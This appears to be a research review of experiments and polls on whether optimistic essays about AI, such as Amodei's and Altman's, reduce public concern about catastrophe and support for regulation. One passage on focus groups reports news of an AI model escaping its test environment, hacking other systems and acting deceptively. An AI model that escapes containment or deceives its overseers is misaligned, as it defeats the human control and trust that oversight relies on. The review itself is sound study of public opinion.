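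A second experiment, with more than 5,000 people, separated anger from fear. Videos of people trapped by a wildfire frightened viewers but had no significant effect on their views about climate change or their willingness to act. Videos that blamed the power company increased support for climate policies and willingness to eat less meat or fly less. These videos also included information about who was at fault, which may have contributed to the effect along with anger. But the result suggests that a warning about AI may persuade more people if it identifies who is responsible.

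The peaceful videos in the first experiment reduced outrage and populist attitudes. Neither effect involved a claim about a company or a technology. An optimistic essay by the head of an AI company could similarly make readers less angry at the company while they continue to think that the government should regulate it.

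## Experiments on messages about AI

Several teams have shown people good news about AI and measured their reactions. But nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read a full positive vision, such as Amodei's essay, and then say how worried they are about catastrophe. The texts used so far have been a handful of headlines, a short article or a politician's statement, and most of them list benefits without describing a future society. These experiments are most useful for testing the claim about urgency, and they can't show whether readers come to think of alignment as solved, because the researchers didn't ask about that.

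### Good news and the fear of extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the data that bear most directly on urgency. Hoes and Gilardi collected them to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. In three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction to the story. Others read headlines about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

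Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but in the third they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. These mixed results are slight evidence against the claim about diverted effort, at least as it applies to attention.

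If positive visions of AI reduce urgency, people who read about its benefits should have rated existential risk lower than people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi show the benefits group's ratings only in a chart and don't discuss this comparison in the text, but they have published their data. The third experiment had 4,800 participants. If its four groups were about equal, each had about 1,200 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. In their earlier work, they also asked participants whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Researchers could use the existing data to check whether good news about AI lowers people's fear of extinction, their willingness to sign, or both.

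Even a clear drop would be hard to interpret, because the control group did not read about AI. As in the climate experiments by Daysh and colleagues, just thinking about the subject may make people more willing to act, which could hide some of the harm the good news does.

### Approving of AI and still wanting caution

In May 2024, 829 Americans read a mock news article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which covered health care, work, public safety and education. Another 877 read a matching article about AI's dangers, and 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Compared with the definition, the article on benefits moved people 0.24 points on a seven-point scale towards thinking that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. It did not reduce their support for federal regulation or their agreement that scientists should understand the possible problems before releasing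 more AI.

The article about dangers had larger effects. It moved people 0.67 points towards thinking the risks outweigh the benefits, and raised support for regulation by 0.21 points and agreement with the statement about caution by 0.31 points.

These readers felt better about AI without wanting fewer safeguards, just as mood improved in the experiment by Algan and colleagues while policy preferences stayed the same. But the question about benefits and risks combines two judgements. If the letter-writer now believes that AI will cure her mother, she could give a higher answer without thinking catastrophe any less likely. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so this rule couldn't remove its impatient members, and the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

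In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested a message about a much narrower benefit. Some of their 2,142 American participants read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if governments also promoted efficiency and low-carbon power. Others read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how much each text changed people's answers on scales from −100 to 100.

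| Statement | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| I will use chatbots more in future | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

Brodeur and colleagues say in their abstract that good news lowers support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. Support fell by 4.2 points, about 2% of the scale. The p-value was 0.069 on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.14 on the usual two-sided test. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. Support fell by 6.0 points among people whose text credited the claims to a news report rather than to scientists (one-sided p = 0.034),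 but this may be a fluke, because the source made almost no difference to most other answers.

A real fall would not have been clear evidence of complacency either, because someone who has just learned that AI saves energy has some reason to want less environmental regulation of the companies that make it. A better test is whether good news about buildings changes how people feel about AI's effect on humanity. Although the news has almost no bearing on that effect, the affect heuristic predicts that it would change their feelings. Environmental optimism rose by 20 points, but optimism about humanity hardly moved, with a plausible range from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8.

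There was some spillover, though. Good news about buildings made people without a paid chatbot subscription more likely to say they would buy one, by 8.0 points (p = 0.021). Bad news about electricity had wider effects, and made people gloomier about AI's effect on humanity. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this may be because the bad news was about AI in general, while the good news concerned heating and cooling. If they are right, an essay like Amodei's, which promises improvements in most areas of life, could affect people's views of AI more widely than the text about buildings did. The question about humanity is too broad to show whether fear of catastrophe changed, since people may think AI is bad for humanity because of unemployment or loneliness.

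### Less willing to sign a petition

The strongest evidence that good news about AI reduces political effort concerns the economy. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table gives the differences from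 that group in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Battiston and colleagues then offered everyone a choice of three petitions on Change.org, one in line with each statement. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one of them. Reading a non-pessimistic statement lowered that share by about 3 percentage points.

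The balanced statement resembles a positive vision that is honest about the danger. People who read it were more likely to want politicians to act, but the statements that included good news made people less willing to sign anything. Measuring only attitudes would have made the balanced statement appear to mobilise people. Perhaps these readers felt that a capable politician was already dealing with the problem, which is how critics expect the letter-writer to react to Amodei's essay. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the pessimistic politician also promised to act.

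This supports the claim about urgency, with some reservations. The statements were about jobs, and people may treat extinction differently. One of the petitions called for more support for AI, so some of those who lost interest might never have signed anything protective. The 3-point drop was also in what people said they would do, and most people who say they will sign a petition don't. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign, but only about 3% went to the website and signed. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

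*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes another case in which people came to like AI more without asking less of government. The researchers had some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain use generative AI. Those people came to view the technology more favourably and did not feel more at risk from it, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. However, trying out a tool is quite different from reading about a future without disease.

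### Hopeful articles that describe the danger

None of these texts combined hope with a description of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Johanna Roniger tested this combination in a master's dissertation at Oxford, which she summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

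The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% rated the risk as "extremely high", compared with 9% after the fearful article. The fearful article also cut the share who rated it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. However, readers found the fearful article less credible, which offset some of its effect.

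Hope increased support for regulating AI at least as much as fear did. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support, the hopeful one most, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, which agrees with Bigsby and Albarracín's finding on response efficacy in frightening messages.

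Support for a six-month pause in some AI development followed a different pattern, with the fearful article raising it most. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support a pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to. A reader who hears that researchers and governments are making progress may well want rules but see no need for a pause. Whether that is complacency depends on how good the progress is, which the experiment can't determine.

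The fearful and hopeful articles both made people somewhat more likely to say they would read more about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. Strong emotion of either kind seemed to increase these intentions. This modestly supports the reply about engagement, but nobody checked whether people followed through.

Roniger acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical methods. One commenter pointed out that she used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles could explain the differences. A larger limitation for the dispute about positive visions is that her hopeful article described ways to reduce the danger rather than a good future, whereas Amodei's essay mostly gives readers reasons to hope for cures. The experiment therefore shows that a hopeful writer can describe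 the danger without losing support for regulation, but it does not show that Amodei's kind of hope would have the same effect.

### Whether people believe the promises

A positive vision can make people complacent only if they believe at least some of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of such a vision in 2026. In July and August, groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial as they listened to messages, to show how they felt about each part. They heard arguments for safety rules and a "techno-optimistic" script that promised rapid gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Respondents did not believe many of these promises. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or make a good tutor for children.

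These were focus groups without random assignment, and Engagious gives no figures. Its researchers were also looking for the best case for safety rules and treated the optimistic script as the opposing side's, so a skilled essayist's version might have persuaded more people. But the reaction resembles one that Troy and colleagues found when they asked people to read about a bright climate future, and many silently argued with it. Someone who doesn't believe that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease has no reason to relax because of that prediction, but she also won't get the hope that is supposed to keep her engaged.

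In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans unattributed quotations about AI. In one, Altman predicted that faster scientific progress could make the future "vastly better than the present"; 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. In another, the investor Marc Andreessen said that developing AI is a moral obligation and not a risk to fear; 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. More people agreed with Altman's passage, which names a benefit without denying the danger. But the survey did not measure whether reading the passage changed people's concern, and someone can agree with Altman about science and still expect a catastrophe.

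People can also find warnings hard to believe. In its first round, Engagious tried to make catastrophe plausible by mentioning that Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, there was news that an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most respondents had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks they had dismissed as scaremongering in the first round now seemed real. The script also changed in other ways between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the shift. Still, the shift fits Mudd's complaint that people can picture the good future but not the bad one. Once respondents had a concrete case, they began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

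Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, doubt that campaigners should talk to the public about extinction at all. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18 and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last overall. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives.

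This method shows which messages people prefer but not how each one affects them. A theme can rank last of the six and still make people more concerned, as Hoes and Gilardi found with headlines about extinction. None of the 18 messages had a hopeful theme, so the results can't show whether a positive vision would have done better or worse than a warning. They do suggest that campaigners who argue over whether to use hope or fear may be overlooking messages about children and jobs that would persuade more people than either.

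The same possibility appears in the focus groups. In the first round, respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An essay could therefore make such people less afraid of extinction without greatly reducing their support for ordinary regulation. It might reduce support more for policies that make sense only if the danger is extreme, such as a pause in AI development. In Roniger's experiment, a pause was the policy for which fear mattered most.

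### The missing experiment

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports on three surveys that the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues, ran between July 2022 and March 2023. In the second survey, 2,931 Americans each read one of twelve short messages or none. Some read a vision of a future in which the public has a say in how companies develop AI, others read a criticism of how companies behave today, and others read the criticism followed by the vision. The institute then asked participants about their support for regulation and whether they thought society could solve the problem.

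The institute's methods supplement gives results for some of the other messages but not for the visions. Each group had only about 225 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.26 standard deviations. The harm in question was bias, and the visions described good rules rather than cured diseases. Researchers would need five groups to find out how an essay like Amodei's affects concern about catastrophe.

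| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Neutral | How today's AI works, with no mention of great benefits or dangers |
| Vision | An excerpt from a real essay about cured diseases and abundance |
| Vision and obstacle | The same excerpt, and why nobody yet knows how to align such powerful AI |
| Vision, obstacle and remedy | The same again, and what governments and citizens could do about it |
| Warning | How AI could cause a catastrophe |

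The neutral text has to be about AI so that every group thinks about the subject. The warning is necessary because the result may depend on which text the positive vision is compared with, as it did with Hornsey and Fielding's climate messages. Researchers could add neutral paragraphs to the shorter texts so that all the texts take equally long to read.

Participants would estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, the chance that researchers solve alignment and the chance that the future with AI is good. Comparing the last two answers would show how many readers had dropped the condition that alignment succeeds. Participants would also say what risk of catastrophe they would accept in return for the benefits. Asking only whether people agree that the risk matters won't work with every audience. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares found that 96% of participants agreed afterwards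 that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority, so a text could hardly raise the figure.

Asking participants about alignment may prompt them to think of it, so it would help to have them write freely first. They could explain in a few sentences how the good future comes about, and researchers would count how many mention, unprompted, that someone has to make the AI safe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a similar task, which tests whether people who read about AI in human terms start to describe it that way themselves.

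Researchers would then ask participants to give up time or money. They could offer a one-click petition and half an hour's help with a letter to their representative, because the size of the request mattered in Kappes and colleagues' experiments. To test whether the positive vision diverts effort from reducing risk, participants could divide a small bonus between themselves, a charity that works on AI safety and one that develops medical AI. If the vision raised donations to medical AI without reducing those to safety, that would count against the claim that it diverts effort. The researchers would repeat the questions and requests six months later.

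Researchers would get more precise results by asking participants for their views before they read as well as after. If the two sets of answers correlated at 0.7, the experiment would need only about half as many participants. But asking readers for the probability of catastrophe just before they read might protect them from the effect under study, as predictions seemed to do in the anagram experiment. Asking a week earlier, or asking only half of the participants beforehand, would be safer.

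The researchers should also analyze everyone they assign to a text, including those who stop reading it. Powdthavee and colleagues did not do this in their study of letters from 2050. If people who dislike an optimistic essay stop reading it and are left out of the analysis, the essay will look more persuasive than it is.

The number of people depends on d, the smallest difference between two groups that the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

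n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people.

| Smallest effect to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.08 | 2,450 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Brodeur and colleagues planned for an effect of 0.20 and calculated that they needed 394 people per group. That is too few here, because hopeful climate messages changed engagement by only 0.08 on average. A reasonable target is an effect of 0.10, which requires 1,570 people per group. Five groups would need 7,850 people, or about 13,000 recruits if only 60% come back after six months. At the 75 cents that Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant, 13,000 recruits would cost about $10,000 before fees, and several times as much for a task that includes a long essay and a letter. With 1,570 people per group, a result of zero would rule out effects larger than about 0.07 in either direction.

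The experiment must measure an action that many people take. If about half of the neutral group gave to charity, the researchers could detect a change of about five percentage points. If the only measure were signatures on a real petition, and 3% of the neutral group signed, they would reliably detect a harmful effect only if the vision halved the number of signatures.

Testing the reply about fatalism would take a much larger sample. If half of the participants were fatalists, researchers would need four times as many people, or about 6,280 in each group, to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between the vision's effect on fatalists and its effect on everyone else. The vision and neutral groups alone would require more people than Battiston and colleagues surveyed in three countries.

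## Surveys: do people who are hopeful about AI worry less?

Until someone runs that experiment, polls can at least show whether the same people feel both hope and worry. If many do, a positive vision could raise hope without lowering concern, which would hardly be possible if the two feelings excluded each other.

Most polls report only totals, which don't show whether hopeful people worry less. If a third of the public is hopeful and two thirds are worried, the two groups could be entirely separate or overlap a great deal. A cross-tabulation is more useful because it shows how the people who gave one answer responded to a second question.

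### Hopeful people who want more regulation

The most relevant cross-tabulation is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults from February and March by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre asked what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it.

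| Expected effect on the country | People | Too little regulation | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

Hopeful people are less likely to want more regulation, but nearly half of them do. In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the centre highlights that 43% of the most hopeful want more regulation, but this figure is imprecise because it is based on only 84 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 11 points either way. The centre also weighted the answers to match the population, which widens the margin to about 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 57%.

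When the groups are combined, about 45% of people who expected a positive effect wanted more regulation (±8 points), compared with 81% of those who expected a negative one (±4 points). This 36-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. But few of the hopeful people thought the government had gone too far. Most of those who didn't want more regulation were content with the existing level, which is also how a complacent person would answer.

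Even if hope causes the whole gap, optimistic essays that turned one adult in twenty from a pessimist into an optimist would lower the share who want more regulation by less than two points, from 65% to about 63%. Essays would therefore have to change a great many minds to affect national opinion much. They could matter more if their readers were unusually influential.

The question about regulation is also only a rough measure of concern about catastrophe, because someone can want stricter rules over children's safety or electricity bills without having thought about extinction.

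### Hope and fear in the same person

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did ask about extinction. In September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. These totals don't show how many people were both hopeful and concerned, but they set a minimum. Only 27% were unconcerned or gave no opinion, so even if all of them were hopeful, at least 7% of adults were both hopeful and concerned, about a fifth of the hopeful. The real overlap is probably larger, since some unconcerned people presumably expect little good from AI.

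The same arithmetic gives a stronger result for policy. In that poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Even if the other 14% were all hopeful, at least 20% of adults expected more good than harm and still supported the standards. So nearly six in ten hopeful people, at minimum, were apparently willing to wait longer for the benefits.

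Many people also expect medical progress from AI, the benefit that Amodei's essay describes most attractively. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a good effect on medical research and 65% wanted more regulation, so at least 22% of adults gave both answers. Among people aged 65 and over, at least 36% did. The letter-writer, who hopes for a cure for her mother and is also afraid of AI, is therefore not unusual. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) similarly found that 69.5% thought using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% expected both.

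Some pollsters let people say they feel both ways. Gallup (2026) found that 52% of Americans thought AI did equal harm and good. In June, 37% told the Pew Research Center they were equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life. In the Annenberg table, the people who expected equal good and harm were the largest group. Together with the optimists, they made up about 40% of those who wanted more regulation. Politicians who want to regulate AI therefore depend partly on people who expect a lot of good from it.

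### American opinion after two years of optimistic essays

On the whole, recent polls show Americans growing more worried about AI, which is not what we would expect if the essays by Amodei and Altman had made them complacent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

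A single poll can mislead because its wording affects the answers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data. Fewer people gave a positive answer when they could choose a middle one, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey.

In Pew's yearly surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and before either essay was published. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10% between 2022 and 2023, and is now 9%.

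Gallup's figures are less steady. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The essays, which appeared while the share was falling, might have contributed to the temporary drop, but so might people's experience of using chatbots. Meanwhile, an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

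These trends make widespread complacency unlikely, but concern might have grown more without the essays. By September, Americans had heard warnings about rogue AI agents, and those warnings could easily have hidden a small calming effect from the essays. The essayists also have little credibility with the public. Only 24% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

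Politics seems to have affected concern more than any essay could, since liberals and conservatives had access to the same essays but their levels of concern diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

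### Countries that are excited about AI

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35% of Americans thought AI's effect on society today was negative, 10% thought it was positive, and most of the rest thought it was mixed. Americans were also more pessimistic about jobs and disinformation than people in most of the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that, across those countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

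Comparing countries can give the opposite answer from comparing people, so countries where people are excited about AI may be a poor test of whether hope makes people careless. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within the United States, however, people who use AI often are more hopeful. In the summer survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 9% of people who had not used it in the past month.

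Even if people did want less regulation in countries where excitement about AI is higher, the reason might be the rules they already have. A German and an American who both say their government regulates AI about the right amount are approving of different things, because Germany is covered by the European Union's AI Act and the United States has no comparable federal law. A fair comparison would ask people everywhere about the same specific rule, such as a safety test before release, and compare hopeful and worried people within each country.

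### Officials and experts

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of about 500 elected local officials each, in spring 2022 and spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who expected a negative effect rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%.

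This may be only weak evidence that losing hope makes officials more careful. If officials' views on regulation had depended on their outlook as much as Annenberg respondents' views did, their loss of hope would have raised support by about 7 points, not 18. The comparison is rough, because the questions and the people were different, but it suggests that much of the increase came from officials who wanted more regulation without having become gloomier. They may have begun to take AI seriously as something governments would have to deal with.

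Experts, too, can expect AI to go well and still think the danger is serious. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, many AI researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey predates Amodei's and Altman's essays, so it doesn't measure how researchers responded to them.

When experts do worry less, it is often because they expect something different to happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones to find where the arguments contradicted each other. About 40% of the disagreements were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could contain the damage from bad ones. Another 26% were about forecasts,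 such as whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually. Only 11% were about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

An expert who worries less because he expects gradual progress may be wrong, but he isn't complacent, since his concern matches his beliefs. A description of a world without cancer should not change his mind, or a pessimist's, because it isn't evidence about how gradually AI will improve or whether people could recover from a failure.

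However, the podcast guests are a small, talkative group, and Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasons people gave in public. A guest who likes technology might adopt whichever forecast lets him stay cheerful, as Masley admits he is tempted to do. He would then argue about forecasts even though he held his view because of his temperament.

### Other explanations for the gap

The 36-point gap between hopeful and pessimistic Americans could exist even if no positive vision had influenced anyone. Political party explains little of the gap, however. Republicans are more hopeful about AI than Democrats (23% against 12%) and less likely to want more regulation (53% against 77%), but if outlook made no difference within each party, party alone would produce a gap of only about 5 points. The same calculation for how often people use AI gives about 2 points.

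Age doesn't explain the gap either. In the spring survey, 21% of Americans aged 65 and over expected a positive effect, compared with 9% of those under 30, yet the older group was no less likely to want more regulation (73% against 70%).

A person's general attitude to technology and business could explain much more. Someone who trusts companies and distrusts regulators will tend to expect good things from AI and want few rules for it, even if they have never read a hopeful essay about AI. The affect heuristic would strengthen this tendency. The centre didn't break down its results by trust in business or feelings about technology, so nobody can repeat the calculation for these attitudes.

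People may also be hopeful about AI because they believe that the government already has it under control, which is a good reason to expect it to turn out well. They would appear in the table as hopeful people who think regulation is about right. If their hope does come from this confidence, a government that regulated AI well might make its citizens more hopeful, and a survey would again find that hopeful people tended to be content with regulation.

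None of these surveys identifies who has read a positive vision. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* comes closest, because it covers both how much people had heard about AI and how much they had used it. When both were considered together, using AI more predicted a less negative outlook but having heard more about it did not, though much of what people had heard was probably bad news.

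Asking people whether they had read Amodei's essay would not solve the problem, because they choose what to read. Technology enthusiasts read it because they already agree with it, and safety researchers read it because it concerns their work. The essay would appear to cause complacency in a survey that reached mostly enthusiasts and alarm in one that reached mostly researchers.

Following the same people over time would rule out some of these explanations. The Annenberg centre interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026, so researchers could check whether those who became more hopeful also became less keen on regulation. Party and temperament hardly change in four months, so they could not explain such a link. But people's outlooks were fairly stable too, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews, and some of the apparent change will come from careless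 answers. With only two interviews, researchers also couldn't tell whether people first became more hopeful or less keen on regulation.

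## Optimistic essays by AI company leaders, 2024–2025

The surveys don't show who had read Amodei or Altman, but the essays show what their readers were told about alignment. Someone who finishes one believing that alignment is solved may have read a claim that it is, found nothing on the subject, or forgotten a warning. The three best-known essays differ in how they treat alignment more than their shared reputation for optimism suggests.

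### Altman's case for more chips

Altman posted *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024. The English text, which Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文* prints below a Chinese translation, is 1,100 words long. He predicts that everyone will eventually have a team of AI experts and every child a tutor in any subject, and that everyone could live better than anyone does now. He writes that superintelligence may arrive in "a few thousand days" (3,000 days would end in December 2032). He expects people to eventually fix the climate, found a space colony and discover all of physics.

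He is confident because deep learning, the method behind today's AI, keeps improving as companies give it more computing power and data. "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems," he writes, but he doesn't list them. He also says it is a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge.

Altman mentions "extremely high-stakes challenges" and admits that the story will not be entirely positive, but he never mentions alignment. The harms he names are job disruption, which doesn't worry him much, and wars over scarce AI. He expects those wars if companies build too little infrastructure, and he expects that scarce AI would mostly serve the rich. The largest danger he names is therefore a reason to build faster, and the only clear condition he attaches to the good future is having enough chips and energy.

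Altman writes that the benefits are so great that people owe it to themselves and the future to work out how to navigate the risks. This supports the defenders of positive visions, who argue that a better future gives people more to lose. In the effort model, it raises V. But in the next sentence he writes that the future "is going to be so bright" that nobody can do it justice, which raises p0 as well. The letter-writer would not learn which risks he means or what she could do about them.

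Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) made a different objection, that AI still invented facts, behaved unpredictably and cost a lot to run. Altman's promises won't reassure readers who share those doubts, but those readers may not worry about superintelligence either.

### A world where everything goes right

Amodei gives far more of his reasoning in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", thinks it could exist as early as 2026, and asks what it would achieve in its first five to ten years.

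His answer depends on how much extra intelligence speeds up each kind of work. It helps less when cells grow at their own pace, when data doesn't exist yet, or when people have to agree to change their habits and laws. In biology, however, he estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress. A few researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments would still take time.

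From this he predicts that people will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and perhaps live to 150. He is less confident about poverty, and describes 20% annual growth in poor countries as a "dream scenario" rather than what he expects by default. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy.

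Amodei expects people to prevent Alzheimer's disease, but warns that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. If the letter-writer gives up on the letter because she now pictures her mother recovering, she is relying on a recovery he did not predict.

Amodei says in the second paragraph that he is describing a world in which "everything goes right", and he repeats this condition near the end. In between, he mentions alignment only once, to say that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to speed things up. He adds in brackets that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". He never estimates the chance that everything goes right, although he has elsewhere put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. A reader who forgets the condition would find little in the long middle of the essay to remind her of it.

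A reader of these essays would, however, be told repeatedly that good outcomes take work. Amodei writes that the future he describes won't happen without "a huge amount of effort and struggle". He usually talks about risks instead because he thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people can greatly change how likely the dangers are. He also doesn't want to sound like a propagandist, a prophet or a science-fiction writer. The first reason implies that an essay on benefits is a poor use of his time, but he wrote one because he thinks fear isn't enough to motivate people and they need something to fight for. This is the reply that positive visions encourage engagement.

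The obstacles he discusses at length are slow experiments, clinical trials, corruption, autocratic governments and people who refuse new treatments. If mental contrasting works as Oettingen believes, readers who compare the future he describes with these obstacles will want to remove them. The letter-writer might then ask her member of parliament to speed up drug approvals.

### Altman names alignment

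Altman (2025) begins *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing that "the takeoff has started". The singularity is the point at which machines overtake human abilities and technology advances faster than people have ever known. Fortune (2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with popularising the term in a 2005 book, where he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045.

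Altman expects systems that find new insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps robots that do useful physical work in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, when robots may build more robots, chip factories and data centres. He says people might begin colonising space by 2035. He also says life may not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

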